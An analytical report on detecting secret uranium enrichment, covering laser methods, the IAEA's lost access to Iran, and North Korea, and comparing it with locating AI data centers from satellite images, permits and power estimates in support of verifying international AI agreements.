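Centrifuges had already removed most of the signs that made diffusion plants visible. From the 1970s, some physicists expected lasers to make enrichment plants even smaller, because a laser might do in a few steps what a centrifuge cascade did in dozens.

### How a laser selects an isotope

Diffusion and centrifuges both rely on the small difference in mass between uranium-235 and uranium-238. Laser methods instead rely on the slightly different wavelengths of light that the two isotopes absorb. A laser tuned to a wavelength that only uranium-235 absorbs excites that isotope and leaves the other almost unaffected. The operator must then remove the excited atoms or molecules before they lose the energy or pass it on.

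One approach works on single atoms. The operator heats uranium metal until it evaporates and lights the vapor with lasers of several colors, which together knock an electron off each uranium-235 atom. An electric field then pulls the charged atoms to a collector. In the debate *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, Mark Raizen and Slakey disagree about the risks of such methods. Raizen, a physicist, writes that the lasers must be very powerful and that American researchers took years to find materials that hot uranium metal would not corrode.

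The other approach uses uranium hexafluoride, the same gas that feeds a centrifuge. Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, models a version in which the hexafluoride, mixed with a carrier gas, expands into a low-pressure chamber and forms a very cold jet, where molecules tend to stick together in pairs. Infrared light with a wavelength of 16 micrometers makes the uranium-235 molecules vibrate, which breaks up their pairs, and the recoil pushes them toward the rim of the jet. Equipment downstream can collect the gas at the rim separately from the gas at the center.

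Laser methods could make a plant smaller because each stage can enrich uranium more. Snyder's 2021 slides, *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, report that Silex Systems, an Australian company, claims an enrichment factor of 2 to 20, meaning that each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by that amount. Natural uranium would reach 90% uranium-235 in 11 stages at a factor of 2 and in three at a factor of 20, compared with 30 to 40 stages in an early centrifuge cascade. But public accounts disagree about how much one pass enriches the uranium. *SILEX*, a recent CSIS commentary, describes only a "modest increase in enrichment" per pass.

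### Programs that ended

The American atomic-vapor program began at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California in 1973 and ended in 1999, mainly because the lasers were too costly and complex, according to Raizen. France ran a similar program until the early 2000s and then chose Urenco's centrifuges for its next enrichment plant. Slakey and Cohen count more than 20 countries that have tried laser enrichment without much success. Most gave up largely because they could make only tiny batches, according to a press article that Law in Action reposted as *Lasers for Nuclear Weapons*.

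A method that fails commercially may still be useful for weapons. Ford (2011), in *From Rags to Enriches*, points out that South Africa made the uranium for its bombs by blowing gas through vortex tubes. This took about 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, more than most estimates for diffusion. A government that wants a few bombs can accept a high price, but it still has to make the process work beyond the laboratory. Being able to produce only small batches is as much a problem for a weapons program as for a fuel company.

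### Secret experiments in South Korea and Iran

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. The Additional Protocol had come into force there in February, and the government was preparing its first declaration under the wider rules. It had earlier refused inspectors' requests to visit the laser laboratories. In November the IAEA reported that the scientists had made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average of about 10% uranium-235 and a maximum of 77%. A significant quantity contains more than a million times as much uranium-235.

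Iran's experiments, including those at Lashkar Ab'ad, came to light during the inquiry that followed the Natanz press conference. According to Christopher Ford, who was then at the State Department, Iranian officials first said that they had used lasers to enrich uranium to about 3% uranium-235. In May 2004 they admitted to about 15%, again in small quantities. Iran said it had ended the work, but in February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had laser enrichment technology. Ford wrote in 2011 that Iran had refused to answer the IAEA's questions about the claim.

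Both governments disclosed the enrichment themselves, South Korea under new reporting duties and Iran under pressure from inspectors. In neither case had anyone measured a signature from a distance. The amounts were so small that the cases provide little evidence about whether outsiders would notice a production plant.

### SILEX, from Sydney to Kentucky

The most advanced laser process is SILEX, short for "separation of isotopes by laser excitation". Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented it in Sydney in the 1990s, according to Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. In 1999 Australia and the United States signed an agreement that allowed the technology to move to the latter, and both governments classified it in June 2001. Silex Systems licensed it exclusively in 2006 to the venture now called Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which General Electric and Hitachi then led.

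On September 25, 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) to build a commercial plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, but GLE never built it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) attributes this to low uranium prices. In April 2016, GE-Hitachi decided to leave the venture. That year GLE agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium hexafluoride from the US government. The material is stored at the closed diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and GLE plans to enrich it nearby to the natural level of 0.7% uranium-235.

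 Each kilogram of natural-grade uranium made this way would take about 1.4 SWU, if the tails start at 0.3% uranium-235 and end at 0.1%.

The company's claims about the technology are separate from the regulator's findings. GLE announced in September 2025 that it had completed a large-scale demonstration, and Silex Systems says the process reached Technology Readiness Level 6 that October. On the US Department of Energy's scale, level 6 means that a pilot-scale prototype has worked under relevant conditions. Level 7, which GLE is now working on, requires a full-scale prototype. CSIS notes that independent verification of the claims about energy use and flexibility "remains limited".

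The NRC licensed the Paducah plant on November 30, 2026, after a 16-month review. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that GLE met the NRC's requirements for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. The license allows up to 6 million SWU a year and enrichment to no more than 8%, according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*. The license does not show that the process will work at that scale or make money. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts the plant's cost at $1.76 billion, and GLE has yet to make a final investment decision. The company hopes to start production by the end of 2030.

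### The physicists' petition

In March 2010 the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen argued in *Nature* that the risks of SILEX outweighed its benefits. They warned of enrichment plants "virtually undetectable by satellites". In a longer version, they calculated that halving the cost of enrichment would save the average American household about 66 cents a month. They wanted the NRC to assess the danger of proliferation before licensing the Wilmington plant.

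That November, the American Physical Society petitioned the NRC to require such an assessment from every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing license. Almost all of the roughly 2,400 commenters supported the petition. The NRC licensed Wilmington before ruling on the petition, which it rejected in 2013.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argued in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that a company lacks access to the intelligence needed for a useful proliferation assessment. It said that the State Department and other agencies were better placed to judge proliferation risks abroad, and that its own rules already protected secret technology and nuclear material. It added that the government had assessed SILEX before signing the agreement with Australia.

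That earlier assessment was a weak answer to the critics. The State Department refused to release it in 2010. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2011) wanted the department to make a new one. It understood that the old assessment had found the practical risk limited because SILEX was unlikely to succeed commercially. If so, an application to build a commercial plant undermined the assessment's main reassurance. Slakey later quoted an admission in an official assessment of SILEX that a laser plant "might be easier to build without detection".

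The commissioners who rejected the petition still told their staff to review the rules periodically for technologies the NRC had not licensed before. Their chairman, Allison Macfarlane, called the existing system "robust and strong" but wanted a more comprehensive strategy for assessing proliferation risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*.

Opponents of a stricter process also doubted that refusing a license would contain the technology. An American official said in 2010 that the rights would then return to Australia, outside U.S. control. Ford argued that the damage had already happened, because other countries had learned from publicity about SILEX that efficient laser enrichment was possible.

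### How visible would a small laser plant be?

The published estimates describe plants of very different sizes.

| Estimate | Plant | Floor area | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company claim cited by Slakey and Cohen | SILEX plant compared with centrifuges | 75% smaller | Substantially lower |
| NRC, 2013 | Commercial plant at Wilmington | One-third to one-half smaller; main building about 56,000 m² | Similar to centrifuges |
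| Snyder, 2016 and 2021 | Secret plant making 32.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | 300 m² | Less than 10 kWh per SWU |

The size of a commercial fuel plant is a poor guide to the size of a secret weapons plant. The NRC used the Wilmington figures to argue that laser plants would be neither small nor hard to detect, but producing a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes only about 5,000 SWU, less than a thousandth of the yearly capacity licensed at Paducah. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012), noting that Khan's centrifuge plant in Pakistan was less than a hundredth the size of a commercial one.

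Snyder's estimate is for the right kind of plant, but the advantage it shows over centrifuges is smaller than it first appears. He assumes 9,000 SWU a year, so at 10 kilowatt-hours per SWU his plant would draw about 10 kilowatts. At the 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU he gives for Urenco, centrifuges doing the same work would draw about 51 kilowatts. At Wood and colleagues' figure of 160 watts per square meter, they would occupy roughly 320 square meters, nearly the same floor area as the lasers. Snyder's slides list saving space as an advantage, but with a question mark beside Urenco.

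Lasers would save more space and power when compared with the Pakistani P-2 centrifuges in Habib's example, which need 500 square meters and 200 kilowatts to make 25 kg a year. But a further reduction in power use would make little difference to an analyst who already cannot find a centrifuge plant that way.

#### Purchases and feed

Purchases have exposed more centrifuge programs than power use has, but they could be weaker evidence of laser enrichment because high-power lasers and precision optics have many civilian uses. According to Snyder's slides, 16-micrometer lasers are already sold without export controls, though each produces only 0.1 to 10 watts and a plant would need many of them. Researchers are also studying the same separation principle to make boron for cancer treatment, which could give a country relevant experience without any work on uranium.

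Other equipment may be easier to track. Slakey said in 2012 that only about half a dozen manufacturers could produce the high-vacuum components. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* (2013) reports the argument that much of a SILEX plant may need custom-made parts, so orders for them would be a warning sign. A country that could make those parts itself could avoid placing such orders.

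A laser plant would still need feed, but perhaps less of it. If the process could economically leave only 0.1% uranium-235 in the tails, a significant quantity would take about 4 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 6. SILEX uses hexafluoride, so inspectors could still look for a conversion plant. The atomic-vapor method starts from uranium metal, so searching for escaped hexafluoride, as Kemp proposed, would not detect a plant that used this method.

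#### Is the process too difficult?

GLE commissioned a private review, which concluded that SILEX posed no greater proliferation risk than centrifuges and was well beyond the abilities of countries seeking their first bomb. GLE did not publish the review. According to Acton, it was seven pages long, including three pages of reviewers' biographies.

The failed programs show that laser enrichment is difficult, but Snyder expects the hardest parts to be extracting the enriched gas and processing it between stages, rather than the lasers themselves. He also warns against treating GLE's success or failure as a measure of what a weapons program could do, since a secret plant would not need to make a profit.

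Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the most important figures are secret. CSIS lists laser wavelengths, pulse timing, the shape of the separator and gas flow among the details that Silex Systems withholds. Nobody outside the project can confirm the process's separation factor, its floor area and electricity use per SWU, or the 2006 claim that it was 1.6 to 16 times as efficient as early centrifuges. The NRC expected laser enrichment plants to have "unique environmental signatures" but did not name them, and GE-Hitachi officials said some of the signatures were classified, according to Ford. Snyder had to build his model from published physics. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016) called his assessment preliminary and asked for a public one based on actual design data.

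Inspectors would also have little experience with laser enrichment. An IAEA report quoted in The National Interest described the agency's knowledge of it as "very limited", because no declared laser plant was operating under safeguards.

### Fifty years of warnings

Concern about lasers and nuclear weapons began soon after the research did. During the dispute over the petition, Richard Lester of MIT told Physics World that people were beginning to worry when he wrote his doctoral thesis on laser enrichment more than 30 years earlier. In 2012 Kemp warned that licensing Wilmington would be a "watershed moment" for proliferation (Loehrke and Cochran, *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation*, 2012).

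No secret laser plant is publicly known to have enriched enough uranium for a bomb. South Korea enriched a fraction of a gram with lasers, and Iran tried both lasers and centrifuges but built its large plants with centrifuges. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, alleged in 2010 that Burma was pursuing laser enrichment for weapons, but Ford judged that it was nowhere near a breakthrough. Pakistan was building a secret centrifuge plant by the late 1970s, less than 20 years after American officials had warned about such plants in 1960. More than twice as much time has passed since work on laser enrichment began.

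This record is good evidence that the earlier laser methods were harder to use than centrifuges. It is weaker evidence that no secret plant exists, because a plant that stayed secret would be missing from the public record. It also provides little evidence about SILEX, which reached pilot scale only in 2025. Slakey and Cohen argue that enrichment technologies have spread to new countries after someone has proved them industrially, and no laser process has yet been proved in that way.

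## 2018–2026: monitoring in Iran and North Korea with little or no access

Laser enrichment is still at the pilot stage, and the plants that worry inspectors most today use centrifuges. While the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the JCPOA) was in full effect, the IAEA could track Iran's declared centrifuges from the rotor workshop to the enrichment hall. By late 2026, the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or exactly where its newest enrichment plant was. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009.

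### How the IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges

On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal. Iran observed the terms for another year and then dropped them in stages. On February 23, 2021, it abandoned the rest, along with the Additional Protocol. From then on, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors could no longer check how many centrifuges Iran was making, how much uranium ore concentrate it was producing, or whether it was working on other ways of separating isotopes.

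Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement required Iran to let them in. By June 2025 Iran had installed 125 full-size cascades at these plants, containing more than 20,000 centrifuges. Inspectors could count those machines, but not any that Iran had built and kept elsewhere.

The IAEA calls an unbroken record of equipment or material "continuity of knowledge". At first, Iran could have filled much of the gap in this record by handing over the agency's camera recordings, but it withheld them. Radio Farda (2021) describes a November dispute over a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel for an attack on the workshop in June and said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras. The agency firmly rejected the idea. A day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that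 the workshop was running, a senior diplomat said the IAEA could not tell whether it was.

That same month, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, warned that inspectors were becoming less able to detect the diversion of assets to undeclared sites. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency now says it cannot restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production. Future inspectors could count the machines that Iran shows them, but they would have no independent record of how many it had made. (A register of AI chips would have a similar gap if it missed a few years of production.)

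Even a small number of uncounted centrifuges could matter. Turning 60% uranium into one significant quantity of weapon-grade material takes about 114 SWU. A single cascade of 164 IR-1 centrifuges could do that in about ten months at 0.87 SWU per machine per year. If each machine did 5 SWU per year, the rate implied by Habib's figures for the Pakistani P-2, it would take about seven weeks. At 200 watts per machine, the cascade would use 33 kilowatts. It would contain less than 1% of the number of centrifuges that inspectors had seen installed by 2025.

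### The June 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on June 22. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The IAEA concluded from commercial satellite images that the strikes had extensively damaged the Natanz plants and probably Fordow. The strikes also hit buildings in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran had made centrifuge parts. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). No inspector has been inside the halls to check. If the estimate is right, the strikes disabled most of the centrifuges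 that inspectors had been able to count, and any that Iran kept elsewhere would make up a much larger share of what it has left.

The IAEA had a better record of the uranium. It estimated that on June 13 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The full amount would be enough for about ten significant quantities if enriched further. As hexafluoride, it weighs about 650 kg without its containers, less than a small car. On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

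Satellite images have given only hints of what happened next. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images did not show what the vehicles carried. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026), one bombed building at Isfahan had a new roof, which would block a satellite's view of any work underneath.

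By September 2026 the IAEA believed that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium, nearly five significant quantities, remained at one site. Up to 240 kg more was even harder to account for. By November, inspectors had not checked this material for 17 months, although the agency aims to detect a diversion of HEU within one month.

### The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Later that day, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to establish a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit on June 13 but canceled when the strikes began that day, and they have never seen the plant.

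As with Fordow, the agency learned of the plant from Iran. In February 2021, Iran had stopped applying the rule requiring early notice of new plants, so the agency had no design information to help it find the plant after the strikes.

In February 2026 the IAEA asked again to examine the design and visit the site. It offered to study the documents in Tehran instead of at Isfahan. Iran replied that the plant had been attacked but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. It also argued that continuing threats made normal inspections legally and practically impossible. The agency answered that Iran could not make its obligations depend on the removal of threats.

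Iran's concern about revealing the new plant's location is understandable, since Israel and the United States had bombed plants it had declared. Even an examination in Tehran could reveal the location. But the same secrecy would help a government that wanted to enrich uranium there without inspection, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections. It has since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could provide no information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock.

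A confidential IAEA report of November 13, seen by Reuters, says the agency does not know the Isfahan plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material". Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the bombed tunnel network, although a senior diplomat described its whereabouts as unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, published in November 2025, also places the planned plant in the tunnels. These assessments narrow the search but do not show whether Iran ever installed centrifuges there, or whether any survived.

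In its assessment, the institute also names Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnel complex, as a place where Iran could rebuild its centrifuge program. Israel believes Iran has stored uranium and advanced centrifuges there. These suspicions are based on images, intelligence and Iran's past statements, and no inspector has confirmed them.

### A referral and a reward

On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Diplomats at the closed meeting said the vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

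The referral is based on Iran's failure to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared places. This breach predates the dispute over the bombed sites. The Security Council is unlikely to take concrete action, because Russia and China have vetoes.

The United States also sought informants. In early November 2026, a State Department program offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment, scientists and related movements, according to Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*. Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* notes that Trump had repeatedly claimed to have obliterated Iran's nuclear capabilities. The reward notice cited the gap in knowledge of Iran's centrifuges. An informant might know of a workshop that satellites cannot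 identify, but a large reward could also attract false reports.

The IAEA has asked for less than a full return to inspection. Its November report encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps", according to *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that Iran had ruled out regular monitoring under current circumstances.

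### North Korea: photographs from above and from inside

Monitoring without access has gone on longer in North Korea. In 2018, independent analysts used satellite images to identify a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. They could see a large hall and follow its construction in older images. Others argued that the site might only make centrifuge parts, and images of the outside could not show which view was right.

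The North Korean government supplied some of the missing evidence in September 2024 and January 2025, when state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges. State media did not name the sites, but analysts could compare the columns, ceilings and room shapes in the photographs with the buildings they had monitored by satellite.

The IAEA used this approach at Yongbyon in 2026. Satellite images had shown construction of a new building there from December 2024, with the exterior finished in May 2025. The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* reports that the agency already suspected it was an enrichment plant. In June 2026 Kim visited an enrichment hall, and state media published photographs. The IAEA matched them with satellite images taken during construction and identified a two-story building, apparently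 the same one, as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. Centrifuges stood on both floors, and the agency estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades like those in the photographs, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*.

The agency also reported signs that enrichment had begun in January 2026 in an annex that North Korea built at Kangson in 2024. In November its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that North Korea was also expanding the original Yongbyon plant. Work on the extension had started in mid-September, and the exterior was finished by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

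Satellite monitoring can therefore reveal new construction within weeks at a site that analysts already watch. It is much less useful for estimating output. Iran's cascades average about 160 machines, while Hecker's hosts in 2010 described 2,000 machines in six cascades, or about 330 in each. At those sizes, 28 cascades would contain about 4,500 to 9,300 centrifuges. If they performed like the P-2 machines in Habib's calculation, they could make roughly 110 to 230 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Even that range assumes the building is full, every machine works all year and North Korea uses the whole plant for weapons material.

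The number of plants is also uncertain. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment facilities every day. Press reports of the IAEA's 2026 findings describe three facilities, two at Yongbyon and one at Kangson. South Korea may have intelligence on another site, or it may be counting buildings differently.

### Small plants or lost access?

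The table compares what outsiders could learn in two hypothetical cases, to separate the effects of small plants from those of lost access. In the first, inspectors regain full access. In the second, they still have no access, but the plants are as large as diffusion plants.

| Unknown | If inspectors had full access | If plants were as large as diffusion plants, without access |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's stock of 60% uranium | They could measure what remains and look for losses | Little change, because the stock would be just as small |
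| Number of Iranian centrifuges | They could count existing machines, but not reconstruct production since 2021 | The number of spare machines would matter less, because a small secret plant would be impractical |
| Isfahan plant | A visit would establish its location and status | Images would probably show the location |
| Undeclared plants in Iran | Records might reveal missing parts, but not where they went | Images would probably reveal them |
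| North Korea's output | They could measure it | Power supply would give a rough upper limit |

Most of the uncertainty about Iran's known uranium and declared plants comes from inspectors' loss of access. Shortly before the strikes, they had measured nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60%, even though the centrifuge plants were no more visible then than they are now. If inspectors return, they can weigh the surviving cylinders and compare the total with the last estimate, although uranium buried or scattered by the bombing may remain hard to account for.

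Inspectors cannot be sure whether Iran has a secret enrichment plant, because such a plant could be small and because they no longer have full records of centrifuge production. Full records could have warned them that centrifuges were missing, though they would not have shown where a missing cascade was. The strikes made the records harder to rebuild, because inspectors would now have to work out how many centrifuges are in the wreckage as well as how many Iran made after 2021.

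The small size of North Korea's enrichment plants made them harder for analysts to identify, but analysts cannot measure output at the known sites mainly because they lack access. IAEA inspectors have never been inside a North Korean centrifuge hall, so if they returned to the country, they would have no earlier count to start from.

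## 2023–2026: finding AI data centers from outside

The IAEA has lost most of its access to Iran's nuclear sites, but no international body has ever had comparable access to AI compute (the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the processing they perform). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance with an agreement on AI. Three are inspections, of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and all three are still proposals.

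Outsiders learn about AI data centers from company statements, local records and overhead photographs. These sources currently reveal a lot because the largest sites use about as much electricity as the big gaseous diffusion plants did.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates the power and computing capacity of AI data centers from public evidence. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. By late November an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it.

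The table lists each site's IT power (the electricity available to its computing equipment) and its computing capacity in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance). The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
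| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50% to these power figures, so New Carlisle could need more than 1,200 megawatts in total. That is more than Reeves's estimate for the Urals diffusion plant and about 60% of what Oak Ridge drew. The 96 data centers on Epoch's list have a combined capacity of 19,600 megawatts, more than New York City's peak demand of about 11,000.

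### What an analyst can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The chips give off so much heat that the building needs cooling units with fans on top, which stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, although in China and some other countries it is often in its own building.

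Construction can reveal a site months or years before its chips start running. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with a resolution of ten meters, can show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters.

Local permits can provide details that photographs leave out. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. The generators' combined power is often close to the site's peak demand, but some of the largest new sites have much less backup power. Permits can also name the owner and show how many buildings the company plans, although plans change.

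Epoch's researchers usually start from a lead. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident while studying the area around a Meta data center in Ohio.

### From fans to megawatts

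Companies often do not publish a site's power capacity, so Epoch estimates it from the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, explained the reasoning in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*: cooling is a good guide to power, and power is a guide to both computing capacity and construction cost. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

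IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

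The method is not always that accurate. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Where Epoch had another estimate, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those cases, so they are a weak test of its accuracy at new sites. Epoch's further analysis suggests that four out of five estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

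Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

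Combining several kinds of evidence gives a firmer estimate. For the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch can estimate how many chips a site has by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including a share of the power used by the servers and network. For many servers, Epoch assumes this other equipment adds 74% to the chip's own power. If a chip uses 1 kilowatt, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power can therefore hold about 57,000 chips.

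As with diffusion plants, a data center's power limits its capacity, and the limit depends on how efficient the equipment is. New Carlisle has the most power of any site on Epoch's list but ranks third by computing capacity. If it had as much computing capacity per megawatt as Abilene, it would have about 1.28 million H100-equivalents, 57% more than Epoch's figure.

Analysts today have one advantage that the CIA lacked, which is that chip makers publish the speed and power use of their products. But a photograph does not show which chips are inside a building, so Epoch often infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The differences in the last column of the table partly reflect those inferences and are not independent measurements.

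Capacity is also different from use. According to Epoch, a site's average power consumption is typically 60 to 80% of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Even an exact power reading would not identify the customer or the task. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a given site are often secret. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for users.

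### How much of the world's compute is on the list

In November 2025, Epoch's list covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. A year later, Epoch estimated that it covered 45% of deployed capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and started with the United States, so the missing share is not an estimate of hidden compute. Epoch acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

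Sales records cover more chips but give less information about where they are because, as with centrifuge parts, knowing who bought them does not show where they were installed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers.

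Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because a million chips as powerful as the H100 would nearly match Colossus 2. That many chips in one place would need about 1,000 megawatts, so the power supply would probably attract attention before the gap in the sales records did. They would be harder to notice if they were spread over many sites.

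*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that documents from their suppliers could help reveal an undeclared site. It proposes using these documents alongside satellite images and inspections of suspicious places.

### Ajman and Memphis

Analysts can also use photographs to check what a company says about a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public images with announcements and permits for two data centers. Its author had worked on Epoch's project, so the study is not a fully independent check on Epoch's methods.

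On October 15, 2024, the company Khazna announced that it had started work on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. That announcement was accurate, since a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the building's steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and images from May and June showed that workers were still laying them. The steel frame did not appear to be nearing completion until August.

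The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Either way, the schedule slipped. In 2024 the company promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the April release gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase".

The study examined the first Colossus data center, which xAI built in Memphis before Colossus 2. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025, showed 35. The study calls this a clear violation. The flight was commissioned specifically to photograph the turbines, so the discovery shows what aircraft can reveal in a country that permits such flights. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

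The study also used the site's substations to estimate its power supply. The city's utility had published the planned capacity of one substation, 150 megawatts. A later image showed another of about the same size, which suggested a total of about 300 megawatts, matching the amount the utility had announced that xAI requested. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the right answer but is too wide a range to enforce a limit of, say, 250.

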